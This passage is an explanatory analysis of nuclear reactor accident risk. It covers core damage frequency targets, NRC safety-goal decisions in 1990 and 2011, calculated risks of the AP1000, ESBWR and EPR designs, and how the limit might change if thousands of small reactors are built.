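MIT's calculation also depends on reactors staying large. The group thought that gas-cooled reactors of 125 to 350 megawatts might provide up to a third of capacity by 2050. If they provided a third, there would be about twice as many small reactors as large ones, and about 2,000 reactors in total. If each had the same core damage frequency as a large reactor, the expected number of accidents in 2050 would be double that of 1,000 large reactors.

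### How designers lowered the core damage frequency

Operators can make an existing plant safer through better training, maintenance and procedures, but major changes to its structure are expensive. Designers of a new plant can change its layout before construction starts. The IAEA's *Implementation of defence in depth for next generation light water reactors* (1997) distinguishes evolutionary designs, which improve on proven plants, from innovative ones, which change more and usually need a prototype. It says that evolutionary designs would probably come first and that most of the advanced designs of the 1990s already followed most of the new guidance.

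Designers can lower CDF by adding safety trains. A train is a complete set of equipment, including pumps, pipes and a power supply, that can do a safety job on its own. The benefit depends on how often one fault disables several trains together. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years, each emergency generator fails to start one time in 100, and any one generator can run the cooling pumps. The table shows how often the plant would lose all power, using invented but reasonable figures for shared faults.

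| Emergency generators | Share of failures that disable all of them | Chance that all fail | Total power losses per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Four | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 2.5 in 100,000 |
| Four | 0.5% | 1 in 20,000 | 2.5 in a million |

If a total loss of power always led to core damage, the risk from this cause alone would be three times the new target at a plant with two generators. In practice, batteries and repairs often let operators prevent the damage. Adding two more generators of the same kind barely reduces the risk, because a fault that stops two of them usually stops all four. Separating the generators and using different models makes shared faults less likely, which lowers the risk tenfold. The EPR, a large French-German reactor, has four redundant sets of safety systems in separate buildings, so that a fire or flood in one building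 should leave the others working.

Passive cooling removes the need for generators in many accidents. Pressurised tanks push water into the reactor, or gravity brings it down from a tank higher up. The AP1000, an American design, can cool itself this way for three days without outside power or operator action. If a passive system failed one time in 1,000, adding it to the plant with two generators would reduce core damage from power loss to about 3 in 100 million per reactor-year. That again assumes that nothing disables both systems together, as an earthquake might if it cut the power and broke the pipes from the tank. The MIT group recommended combining passive and powered systems.

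A core catcher is a structure beneath the reactor that collects molten fuel and cools it. In the EPR, the fuel spreads over a wide floor, where water can carry its heat away. This makes a large release less likely by keeping the fuel from melting through the floor of the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. It doesn't lower CDF, because the catcher is needed only after the core has melted. Core catchers therefore help designers meet WENRA's core melt objective more than INSAG's target of 1 in 100,000.

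The MIT group assumed that containment would fail in about one in ten core damage accidents. A plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years would then have a large release about once in a million reactor-years, which matches INSAG's limit for future plants.

### The plan to triple nuclear capacity

MIT's scenario has not happened so far. The world had about 440 reactors when MIT published its study in 2003, and only 413 at the end of 2025. If capacity had grown at a constant annual rate to reach 1,000 gigawatts in 2050, it would have passed 550 gigawatts by now.

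Governments have since adopted a similar goal, with less time to reach it. At the COP28 climate conference in December 2023, more than 20 countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, from about 390 gigawatts in 2020 to nearly 1,200. MIT's scenario required 20 to 25 new large plants a year, compared with a past average of 16. Tripling capacity by 2050 would now take more than 30 a year, not counting replacements for plants that retire.

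Suppose the number of large reactors rises steadily from 413 in 2025 to 1,200 in 2050, then stays level until 2075. They would run for about 50,000 reactor-years in total. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, the expected number of core damage accidents over the 50 years would be about five. At 1 in 100,000, it would be about 0.5. If today's reactors stay at 1 in 10,000 and retire steadily over 40 years, while all new ones meet the stricter target, the expected number is about 1.2.

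Today's reactors would account for two thirds of that risk but only about a sixth of the reactor-years. Halving their core damage frequency would prevent about 0.4 accidents over the period, slightly more than making the new reactors another ten times safer.

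## Why did the US nuclear regulator keep the same goal for new reactors?

In 1990 and again in 2010, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed holding new reactors to stricter risk figures than old ones. Both times, the commissioners who run the agency kept the existing goals. They had already decided how much risk a plant may add to its neighbours' lives, and that amount does not depend on how many other plants the country has.

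### What the 1986 goals limit

The NRC began work on safety goals after the Three Mile Island accident and adopted them in 1986. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history, describes several drafts of them. The first goal in the 1983 trial version was that no individual should bear a significant additional risk to life and health from a nuclear plant. The second was that the risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

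The numerical objectives behind these goals allow a plant to add at most 0.1% to its neighbours' risks of prompt accidental death and of fatal cancer from other causes. If an American has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident in a given year and a 1 in 500 chance of dying of cancer, the plant may add at most a 1 in 2 million chance of prompt death and a 1 in 500,000 chance of death from cancer a year.

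The second goal is about society as a whole, but both limits concern people near one plant, so neither tightens as the number of plants grows.

The drafts also show the Commission deciding when to stop asking plants for more safety. In 1982 it proposed that risks to society should be "as low as reasonably achievable", which would have pressed plants to keep reducing risk even after they met the numerical goals. In 1983 it dropped the phrase and ruled out further cost-benefit analysis for any plant that met all the objectives. By 1990 it was describing the goals as defining "how safe is safe enough".

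### How the core damage figure relates to the goals

To check the health objectives directly, an analyst has to estimate how much radioactive material escapes, where the wind carries it and how many people leave in time. The Commission thought these estimates were very uncertain, so in 1982 it also proposed a simpler guideline that the chance of a large-scale core melt should normally be below 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. In *Implementation of the Safety Goals*, its decision of 15 June 1990, the Commission called the same figure for core damage "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". It also accepted an objective for the next generation of designs that the containment should fail in no more than one in ten core damage accidents.

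Together these figures allow a plant one accident with both core damage and containment failure every 100,000 years. With the round figures above, the plant stays within its allowance if such an accident would give the average neighbour less than a 5% chance of prompt death and less than a 20% chance of fatal cancer. The NRC had reviewed risk assessments for a sample of existing plants and found that the plants did better than the health objectives required.

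Others had derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year from the expected size of the nuclear programme. According to the NRC, the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed it in 1981 so that the expected population of reactors would have an accident as serious as Three Mile Island about once in several decades. If "several decades" means 30 to 50 years, that implies about 200 to 330 reactors. Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor manufacturer, linked the same frequency to accidents with an even chance of happening during the whole American nuclear programme. That implies a programme of about 7,000 reactor-years, or 100 reactors running for 70 years. By either argument, a larger programme would need a stricter figure. The Commission proposed the same figure in 1982, but justified it by the uncertainty of risk assessments rather than the size of the fleet.

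### The refusal of 1990

In January 1990, the NRC staff asked the Commission to settle the rules for evolutionary water-cooled reactors. Their paper, *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues* (SECY-90-016), repeated an earlier staff recommendation that each new design have a core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000. General Electric had already committed to this for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, and the Electric Power Research Institute had set the same goal.

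The NRC's outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards opposed requiring tighter standards. In their April 1990 letter, *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor Certification Issues*, they did not object to companies choosing tighter standards for their own purposes. But they thought the NRC's policy was to regulate to an adequate level of safety, "not to the highest level that is possible".

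Two members of the committee, Harold Lewis and James Carroll, accused the staff of a "usurpation of power" for using goals that the Commission had not approved. The staff had defended its figures as consistent with the Commission's. Lewis and Carroll replied that any stricter figure would also be consistent, so the staff could regulate as far beyond the policy as it liked. William Kerr, David Ward and Carroll partly blamed the Commission, which had said it expected future reactors to be safer but had not made clear whether this was an order or a prediction. They quoted a 1988 NRC document, according to which the Commission "expects but does not require" wider safety margins.

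The Commission sided with the committee in a memorandum of 26 June 1990, also titled *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues*. Four of the five commissioners rejected 1 in 100,000 and kept 1 in 10,000 because they thought the NRC should not turn the industry's objectives into new requirements. Kenneth Rogers, the fifth, would have let the staff use the stricter figure as an expected design target. Applicants would have had to show that they had taken reasonable steps to reach it, but could still have been approved if they missed it.

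Eleven days earlier, the Commission had explained its reasoning more fully in its decision on the safety goals. It applauded the industry's commitment to 1 in 100,000 and saw it as evidence that companies were already responding to its policy. But it said that current and future reactors of the same general type should have the same objectives. It also considered risk assessment results too uncertain to use as licensing requirements, a reason that applies as much to 1 in 10,000 as to 1 in 100,000.

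The Commission's figures are hard to reconcile. In June 1990 it also approved a limit on large releases of 1 in a million per year. A reactor with a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 10,000 and a containment that fails one time in ten would exceed this limit tenfold if every such failure led to a large release. To meet the limit, the reactor would need either the CDF of 1 in 100,000 that the Commission had just rejected or a containment that fails only one time in 100. Some containment failures would release much less than others, but the Commission had not agreed on what counted as large. In 1993 the staff recommended that the NRC stop trying to define a large release, and the Commission later agreed, according to NRC's *Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors* (2012).

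New reactors did face some stricter equipment rules after 1990. The Commission approved most of the staff's specific proposals, including a backup power source of a different design, better fire protection, and a system to lower the pressure in the reactor before molten fuel could burst out. These measures reduce the risk of a severe accident without committing the NRC to a numerical target.

### Could owners use up the extra safety?

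By 2010 the calculated core damage frequencies of new designs were 10 to 1,000 times lower than those of existing plants. In NRC's *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (2010), or SECY-10-0121, the staff raised a new worry, that a company might win approval for a very safe plant and then give up much of that safety during operation.

The NRC's guidance lets owners change a plant's equipment or procedures if, among other conditions, the change raises the core damage frequency by only a small amount. It defines "small" relative to the national safety goals, not the plant's own risk. The table shows the effect of adding 1 in a million per reactor-year.

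| CDF before the change | CDF after the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 19,600 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 909,000 | 1,000% |

Inspections had the same problem. The NRC decides how strongly to respond to a fault largely by how much it raises the core damage frequency, so a serious decline at a very safe plant might never trigger a response.

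The staff offered the NRC three options: leave its guidance alone, adjust it to protect the new plants' margins, or set lower numerical thresholds for new plants. The staff recommended the second, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed. Lower thresholds would have given owners of safer plants less freedom than owners of older ones, which might discourage companies from paying for extra safety features.

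Biff Bradley of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argued at a Commission meeting in October 2010 that the existing guidance already protected the margins (NRC, *Briefing on Alternative Risk Metrics for New Light Water Reactors*, 2010). Under one programme, for example, an owner could keep a piece of safety equipment out of service for at most 30 days, however little the calculated risk increased. He added that core damage frequencies at operating plants had fallen since the NRC adopted its guidance. Ken Canavan of the Electric Power Research Institute wanted the NRC to be able to say that "the speed limit is the same for everybody on the highway", even if new plants drove a little slower.

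Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought it would be a "bait and switch" if the public accepted new reactors because they were much safer and the owners then made them less safe. A new plant has so many backups that an owner could neglect one for a long time with little effect on the total risk. Lyman said that if only fixed time limits prevented such neglect, the NRC was no longer basing its decisions on risk.

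He also thought that conflicting statements left the public unsure whether the new designs were safer. The NRC's staff estimated that the new designs had far lower core damage frequencies than existing plants, while the Nuclear Energy Institute expected the gap to narrow once analysts included earthquakes and other external events. Bradley still wanted owners of new plants to be able to use the extra margin for operating freedom. But a large margin is worth protecting, and new plants have a weaker claim to extra freedom if the margin is small.

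### The reply of 2011

The commissioners' written votes, published as *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (2011), show that they disagreed more about the guidance than about the goals. Kristine Svinicki called the challenge of regulating safer reactors "a problem worth having". She doubted the more alarming scenarios and wanted the staff to test them against the existing rules. William Magwood asked, "What incentive would licensees have to make changes to reduce safety?" He argued that many of the features that made new plants safer also made them cheaper to run. William Ostendorff thought it would be unfair to change course after companies had applied for licences under the old policy.

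George Apostolakis, an expert in risk assessment, was the only commissioner to approve the staff's recommendation outright. He accepted that the goals defined what was safe enough and that safer plants should have more operating freedom. But the Commission also expected new plants to have wider margins, so the NRC needed to know whether those margins were shrinking. He admitted that these considerations partly conflicted and wanted the staff to spend a year working out how to reconcile them.

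The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, supported the aim of protecting the margins and gave another reason the figures might need to change. The goals limit reactor risk to a share of people's other risks, so the permitted risk should fall if other industries become safer, though building more reactors would not lower it. For example, halving the risk of other fatal accidents would halve the risk of prompt death that a plant may pose. The benchmarks for core damage and releases might then need tightening even if the goals stayed the same.

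The Commission replied to the staff on 2 March 2011, nine days before the tsunami struck Fukushima. It reaffirmed that the existing goals and the guidance based on them "are sufficient for new plants", and said that safer reactors should have greater operational flexibility. It told the staff to keep using the existing framework and to test it with the industry and other interested parties.

### What the tests found

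These exercises, which the NRC describes, partly supported each side. The staff found no likely change to a plant's licence conditions that would significantly reduce the new reactors' margins. Much of this protection came from fixed rules, such as limits on how long equipment could be out of service, as Bradley had said. One possible gap was that an owner might be able to alter certain severe accident features without the NRC's prior approval.

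The staff found more problems with the oversight of running plants. They took real faults from existing reactors and worked out how the NRC would have responded to similar ones at new plants. The existing risk thresholds were generally acceptable, but an index that tracks the reliability of backup systems would be largely ineffective for new designs with powered safety systems and might be meaningless for those with passive ones. The staff proposed adding fixed criteria, such as limits on repeated equipment failures.

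In 2014 the Commission turned down a later staff plan to supplement the calculated risk of inspection findings at new reactors with qualitative measures. In NRC's *Recommendations for Risk-Informing the Reactor Oversight Process for New Reactors* (2014), it instead told the staff to develop a structured assessment for events that a plant's risk model does not cover. The NRC thus accepted that the models had gaps, but it did not treat the lower calculated risk of new reactors as a reason to give them a separate approach.

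### The argument from fleet size

Lyman was one of the few people in this debate to start from the total number of accidents. At the 2010 meeting he estimated that the United States had a 0.5% to 1% chance of a core damage accident each year. He thought this was already too high, and certainly too high for a large expansion of nuclear power unless safety improved significantly. With the 104 reactors operating at the time, his estimate implies an average core damage frequency (CDF) of about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. His lower figure of 0.5% matches the roughly 1 in 200 a year that Siu and colleagues later calculated for the fleet.

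He also recalled that James Asselstine had dissented from the Commission's original policy on advanced reactors because it encouraged safety improvements without requiring them. Gary Miller, who worked on risk assessment for the manufacturer GE-Hitachi, told the same meeting that public expectations were much higher in Europe, where utilities asked for additional features to contain severe accidents. He thought Chernobyl was part of the reason.

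The commissioners' votes did not answer Lyman's point about total risk. Magwood described the safety goals as a floor for each plant, but such a floor does not limit the number of plants. That is adequate if the NRC's only task is to protect each person living near a plant, but the second of the 1986 goals concerns risk to society, and an accident can also harm people who live far from any reactor through higher taxes, lost electricity or contaminated farmland.

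### Reform since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance, as Power Magazine reports. The order also sets a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. It does not call for a correspondingly lower accident risk per reactor.

The order told the NRC to reconsider its use of the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at very low doses. Replacing that model could loosen the 1986 cancer objective in practice without changing its wording. If analysts assume that low doses cause fewer cancers, they will calculate fewer deaths from the same release, which makes the 0.1% limit easier to meet. Replacing the model would not affect the objective for prompt deaths, because only very high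 doses kill quickly.

The NRC had already been writing Part 53, a set of licensing rules meant to suit any type of reactor. Core damage frequency works well for water-cooled reactors with solid fuel, but it makes little sense for designs whose fuel is normally molten. The version proposed in 2024 therefore required a comprehensive risk metric, a broader measure of risk that still covers only one plant at a time. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) called this requirement a departure from the NRC's earlier use of such measures. In 1990 the Commission had ruled out calculated risk figures as licensing requirements.

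The NRC has since proposed to align its two older sets of licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, with Part 53. One stated purpose is to support more electricity generation for the grid, according to Power Magazine.

The next table shows how the executive order's expansion could change the total. It assumes that 100 existing reactors keep running at 1 in 20,000 and that companies add 300 new one-gigawatt reactors.

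| CDF of the 300 new reactors | Expected core damage accidents per year | Average gap between accidents | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None built | 0.0050 | 200 years | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0350 | 29 years | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0080 | 125 years | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0053 | 189 years | 5% |

If the new reactors only just met the NRC's benchmark, accidents would become seven times as frequent. If they only just met the stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 that the Commission rejected in 1990, accidents would become 60% more frequent. Manufacturers calculate a risk of 1 in a million or lower for many of their new designs. If the new reactors were that safe, the total frequency of accidents would hardly change, and the NRC's refusal to tighten the goal would have made little difference.

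## Are new reactors as safe as their calculated figures say?

Nobody can tell yet. Designers of new reactors calculate core damage frequencies (CDFs) of about 1 in a million per reactor-year or lower. The world's reactors have had a major core damage accident about once in 4,000 to 7,000 reactor-years. Those accidents all happened at older plants, so the new designs are very probably safer than this record suggests. But the calculations leave out some causes of accidents and rely on estimates that cannot be checked against experience at such low rates.

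### What the figures include

A quoted CDF often covers only part of the risk. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* gives 1 in 4.1 million per reactor-year for faults that start inside the plant while it is running at power. Fires, floods and shutdown periods have separate figures. The NRC's evaluation of GE-Hitachi's ESBWR, a boiling-water reactor with passive cooling, gives 1 in 61 million, again only for internal faults at power. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report on the EPR for British regulators, gives a total of 1 in 1.4 million, which includes fires, floods, shutdown and some external hazards.

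The next table gives these figures as core damage accidents per 100 million reactor-years. A dash means the column's total excludes that cause.

| Cause | AP1000 | ESBWR | UK EPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal faults at power | 24.1 | 1.65 | 46.1 |
| Internal faults during shutdown | 10.3 | – | 7.1 |
| Fires and floods inside the plant | 6.0 | 1.58 | 10.1 |
| High winds (ESBWR) or loss of cooling water from outside (EPR) | – | 0.9 | 7.6 |
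| Earthquakes | – | – | – |
| Total | 40.4 | 4.1 | 70.8 |
| Total as a rate per reactor-year | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 1.4 million |

The EPR has 43 times the risk of the ESBWR by the headline figures and 17 times by the wider totals. Westinghouse also states that 50 AP1000s running for 60 years each would have a combined chance of core damage below 0.001. That is true for internal faults at power alone (0.0007), but adding the other causes in the table raises the chance to 0.0012.

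None of the totals includes earthquakes. Instead, the designers estimated the ground acceleration each plant should survive with high confidence, which was 0.5 g for the AP1000 and 0.84 g for the ESBWR, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Calculating how often earthquakes would cause core damage also requires knowing how often strong ones strike a particular site, and a standard design has no site yet. If earthquakes caused core damage once in a million years at some site, they would more than triple the AP1000's total. For the ESBWR, GE-Hitachi assumed that important components would be strong enough and left each plant's owner to check the finished equipment against that assumption.

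EDF and AREVA expected the EPR to meet its target of 1 in 100,000 even after they added earthquakes and the external hazards they had not yet analysed. The EPR would miss the target only if those hazards contributed 13 times as much risk as everything else combined.

NuScale's US460 is a small modular reactor plant with six 77-megawatt modules in a shared pool. Its CDF is "significantly lower" than that of the current American fleet, according to Power Magazine's account of the NRC's review. NuScale's *Response to SDAA Audit Question* gives the CDF per module, so the frequency of core damage accidents for the whole plant could be up to six times the stated figure. NuScale assessed fires, floods, high winds and shutdown as well as internal faults, but for earthquakes it too calculated only a margin.

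### What the record shows

By the end of 2025 the world's power reactors had run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. The three best-known accidents damaged five reactors, one each at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Dai-ichi. Longer lists include partial melts in early or experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Lucens in Switzerland in 1969. The rate depends on which of these count:

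| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Very large releases only (Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one) | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The same, with three reactors at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Visualizing Energy's ten core melts, with Fukushima as one | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| The same, with three reactors at Fukushima | 12 | 1 in 1,700 |

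Core damage frequency (CDF) is a rate per reactor, so a comparison with calculated figures should count Fukushima's three meltdowns separately. An estimate of how often the public will face a nuclear emergency should count them as one event, because one tsunami caused all three.

Chance adds more uncertainty. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any true rate between about one per 32,000 and one per 2,300 reactor-years. The roughly 6,000 reactor-years between Fukushima and the end of 2025 passed without another core damage accident, but that doesn't narrow the range much. Even if the old rate of one per 6,700 reactor-years still applied, the chance of such a run was about 40%.

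The record is fairly close to what older plants' calculations would predict. At one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the limit INSAG proposed for existing plants, 20,000 reactor-years would produce two accidents on average, and the chance of three or more would be about a third. At one per 20,000, the recent American average, that chance would be 8%. At the EPR's calculated rate, the expected number of accidents would be 0.014.

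### Three statistical studies

Researchers who have analysed the record in more detail disagree about whether reactors have become safer, partly because they count different things.

In *How safe is nuclear power?*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, or slightly more than one per decade among 400 reactors. They also tested whether operators had learned from earlier accidents and found little or no improvement, depending on which list of accidents they used. The IAEA publishes no complete list, so they used one from the *Guardian* newspaper and another by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. No core melt occurred between the paper's publication and the end of 2025, but at their estimated rate, a decade without one has about a one in three chance.

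Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured accidents by cost and found that events costing more than $20 million became less frequent after the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl. They expected the rate to stay near 0.003 per reactor-year, or just over one event a year worldwide. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

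Their models estimated a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years, and of one at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. With 400 reactors, that is roughly one event per 6,000 to 12,000 reactor-years at the Three Mile Island level and one per 35,000 to 87,000 at the Fukushima level. These are not core damage frequencies, because an expensive accident need not damage the core. They also don't account for any safety improvements made after Fukushima.

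Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, objected to treating accidents as independent events with a constant rate. They used a model that gives recent years more weight, and estimated that Fukushima raised the expected frequency of a core meltdown in the following year tenfold.

That result depends heavily on the method. Most core melts happened decades ago, so a model that gives old events less weight predicted very few new ones, and a single accident then raised its forecast sharply. In a simple average over the whole record, going from nine core melts to ten raises the rate by only 11%. The weighted model may change too much after one accident, but a simple average takes too long to reflect real improvement.

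The three studies provide little evidence about the safety of the AP1000 or the EPR. These two designs have run for well under 100 reactor-years combined, and nobody has built an ESBWR.

### Why the calculations may be too low

The age of the plants explains part of the gap between the record and the new figures. Chernobyl's reactor had no full containment, and new designs remove some of the weaknesses that earlier assessments found. For example, the AP1000's cooling pumps have no shaft seals. At older plants, these seals can leak when they lose cooling, and such leaks are often a significant part of the calculated risk. There are also four reasons to think the new figures are too low.

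Once a design has many backups, most of the remaining risk comes from common-cause failures, in which several parts fail together. In the AP1000 these include several valves of one type failing to open, blocked strainers and a software error in every channel at once. When GE-Hitachi removed all common-cause failures from its ESBWR model, the calculated core damage frequency fell a thousandfold. Nearly all of the calculated risk therefore depends on estimates of how often similar parts fail together, and GE-Hitachi used generic factors where it had no data for a component. In the ESBWR accidents that contribute most to the risk, one common-cause failure is not enough to damage the core. If two must coincide and analysts have underestimated the probability of each by a factor of ten, the accident is 100 times as likely as they think.

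**Weak natural forces.** Gravity and natural circulation push water much more weakly than pumps do. NRC staff pointed out that the uncertainty in these forces can be as large as the forces themselves, so cooling might fall short even if every valve opened. GE-Hitachi responded with simulations that varied the main assumptions. They showed, for example, that three of the eight pressure-relief valves were enough after a medium-sized pipe break, whereas the risk assessment had assumed four were needed.

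Calculated figures can miss hazards. The tsunami at Fukushima was far higher than the plant's defences. EDF analysed the EPR's external hazards for a generic British coastal or estuary site, and a real site may have worse ones. AREVA NP's *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* excludes sabotage, whose frequency nobody knows how to calculate. In a study of the full risk from one American site, the NRC had to go beyond standard practice to model accidents at several reactors together and accidents involving spent fuel.

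**People and organisations.** After certain small leaks, EPR operators have 30 minutes to start a rapid cooldown, and EDF and AREVA estimate that the operators would fail about one time in 23. Another task, keeping the emergency water tanks supplied, has an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If operators always failed at it, the EPR's CDF would rise 190-fold to about 1 in 7,400. The AP1000 depends less on its operators. If they took none of the actions in the model, its CDF for internal faults at power would still be 1 in 71,000.

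But that test assumes operators do nothing, and sometimes they do the wrong thing. At Three Mile Island, they cut back the emergency cooling water because they misread the state of the reactor. Organisations can also make bad decisions, which an event tree of pumps and valves does not include. Three years before the Fukushima accident, engineers at the plant's owner estimated that a tsunami could reach about 15 metres, but the company did not strengthen the plant in time.

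Other assumptions overstate the risk. Westinghouse and GE-Hitachi both assumed that a fire disables all the equipment in its area, although most real fires stay small. Westinghouse also assumed about one serious fire every four reactor-years, far more than existing plants have had. But the totals are still not safe upper limits, because cautious assumptions about known hazards cannot make up for an unknown amount of risk from hazards the analysts left out.

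### What the calculations are good for

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) reply that it is mainly useful for comparing designs and finding weak points, and that it remains useful for this even if the final number is far off. For example, GE-Hitachi's early assessment of the ESBWR showed that a broken fire-protection pipe could flood the control building, so the designers moved the pipes outside. After analysing fires, they also added physically separate routes for cooling water. Both changes make the plant safer whether the true core damage frequency is 1 in 24 million or 1 in 100,000.

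The NRC's staff take a similar view of design-stage assessments. Their review of the US460, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation*, concentrated on what the risk assessment showed about the design, because details such as cable routes and maintenance procedures did not exist yet.

This reply is a good defence of PRA as a design tool, but a weaker defence of comparisons between very different reactors, because an error cancels out only if it affects both designs equally. For example, a model that underestimates common-cause failures will understate the risk of a reactor with many backups more than that of a reactor with few. The reply also doesn't help a regulator judge whether a plant meets a numerical limit, because that requires the final number to be right.

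### A target that reactors meet on paper

Confirming from experience that new reactors are as safe as calculated would take centuries. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that reactors meet a limit of 1 accident in 100,000 per reactor per year takes about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 750 years for 400 reactors. Confirming the AP1000's total of 1 in 2.5 million would take more than 7 million reactor-years.

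Even for a large fleet, a record without accidents would be weak evidence that the calculated figures are right. If the 50 AP1000s in Westinghouse's example really had a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, about 250 times the calculated total, they would still have a 74% chance of completing all 3,000 reactor-years without core damage. An accident would be much stronger evidence that the calculation was wrong, because a correct calculation would imply only about a 1 in 800 chance of any core damage over that period.

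When a regulator tightens a target from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, designers show by calculation that they meet it, and nobody can confirm the result from the operating record. The stricter target may still lead to real improvements, such as separate safety systems or passive cooling. But a regulator who uses it to offset growth in the number of reactors is relying on an unconfirmed calculation.

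When a calculated rate is very low, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than the result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AP1000 assessment missed something serious enough to make the true rate 1 in 10,000. That possibility alone adds 1 in a million to the expected rate, an amount more than twice the calculated total.

A low calculated CDF can also discourage further safety work. NuScale calculated that removing all severe accident risk from a six-module plant would be worth at most $110,000. It found no improvement to the reactor worth making, since each one it considered would cost more than $100,000 and remove only part of the risk. The benefit is proportional to the accident frequency, so if the true frequency were 100 times the calculated one, the maximum benefit would be $11 million and some of the rejected improvements might be worth their cost.

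### Partial checks

Regulators can test parts of a calculation but not the whole. Pumps, valves, generators and outside power supplies fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. GE-Hitachi, for example, took its frequency of hurricane-related power losses from 19 years of records at plants in Florida, Louisiana and North Carolina. Such data fit new designs less well. NuScale estimated how often some pipes would break from the record of ordinary service-water pipes at existing plants. When it doubled the estimated frequency of one type of break, its conclusions didn't change.

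Outside reviewers can also challenge the assumptions. The NRC's staff sent GE-Hitachi more than 300 questions about the ESBWR's risk assessment and severe accident analysis. One was about the assumption that hurricanes and tornadoes could not seriously damage the strongest buildings. GE-Hitachi first answered that the buildings could withstand earthquakes. The staff rejected this and asked about design flaws and construction errors. The company eventually supplied curves from a published paper that related wind speed to building damage, but could not explain where they came from. The staff accepted the assumption only after they had contacted the paper's author themselves and concluded that the curves were cautious, which was work that should have supported the assumption from the start.

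Such scrutiny varies, and the NRC does not require an independent peer review of the risk assessment for a standard design. NuScale itself checked the US460's assessment against an industry standard, and NRC staff audited a sample of that check. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reports that, for an earlier NuScale design, the NRC's outside advisers found several unfinished items that could affect risk. The advisers asked to see an updated risk assessment and a plan for recovering if water with too little boron, which absorbs neutrons, reached the core and sped up the nuclear reaction.

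Precursor studies come closest to testing the total calculated risk, because they start from real incidents and equipment failures. Analysts take an incident, such as a power loss during which a backup generator also failed, and calculate how likely it was to end in core damage. The NRC has done this for American plants since 1979. The calculation uses the same kind of event tree as a PRA, so it can miss the same accident paths.

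Long before an accident happens, precursors can show that a calculated CDF is much too low. If 100 AP1000s met their calculated total CDF, the expected number of core damage accidents among them would be 0.00004 a year. A single incident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage would equal about 25 years of that risk, and two or three such incidents in a decade would be strong evidence that the CDF was too low.

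## What limit should each small reactor meet if thousands are built?

The limit depends on whether a regulator counts accidents or the harm they do. If two hundred 5-megawatt reactors replace one 1,000-megawatt reactor and all meet the same core damage target, the expected number of accidents rises 200-fold. But each small reactor contains far less radioactive material, so the expected release may not rise.

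Microreactors, the smallest small modular reactors, are built in factories and produce up to a few tens of megawatts. In *Nth-of-a-Kind Microreactor Licensing and Deployment Considerations*, a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, Gavrilas (2025) expects each to hold about 1% or less of the radioactive material in a typical large reactor. The NRC's staff knew of more than 15 potential designs in 2025 (NRC). In spring 2026 the agency proposed special licensing rules for microreactors, known as Part 57 (*Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, 2026). No commercial microreactor was then running anywhere, according to Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules*.

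The plans vary greatly in scale. In 2025 Ontario approved the first of four 300-megawatt reactors at its Darlington site. The same year, the American company Last Energy announced 30 reactors of 20 megawatts each for a site in Texas. Radiant, another American company, chose a site in Tennessee for a factory where it wants to make up to 50 one-megawatt reactors a year. Meeting President Trump's goal of 300 more gigawatts of American nuclear capacity entirely with 5-megawatt reactors would take 60,000 of them. That is an extreme case, but even a tenth of that capacity would take 6,000.

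### Two hundred reactors in place of one

The table below starts from the common target for new reactors, a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. It assumes that the release from an accident is proportional to the reactor's power.

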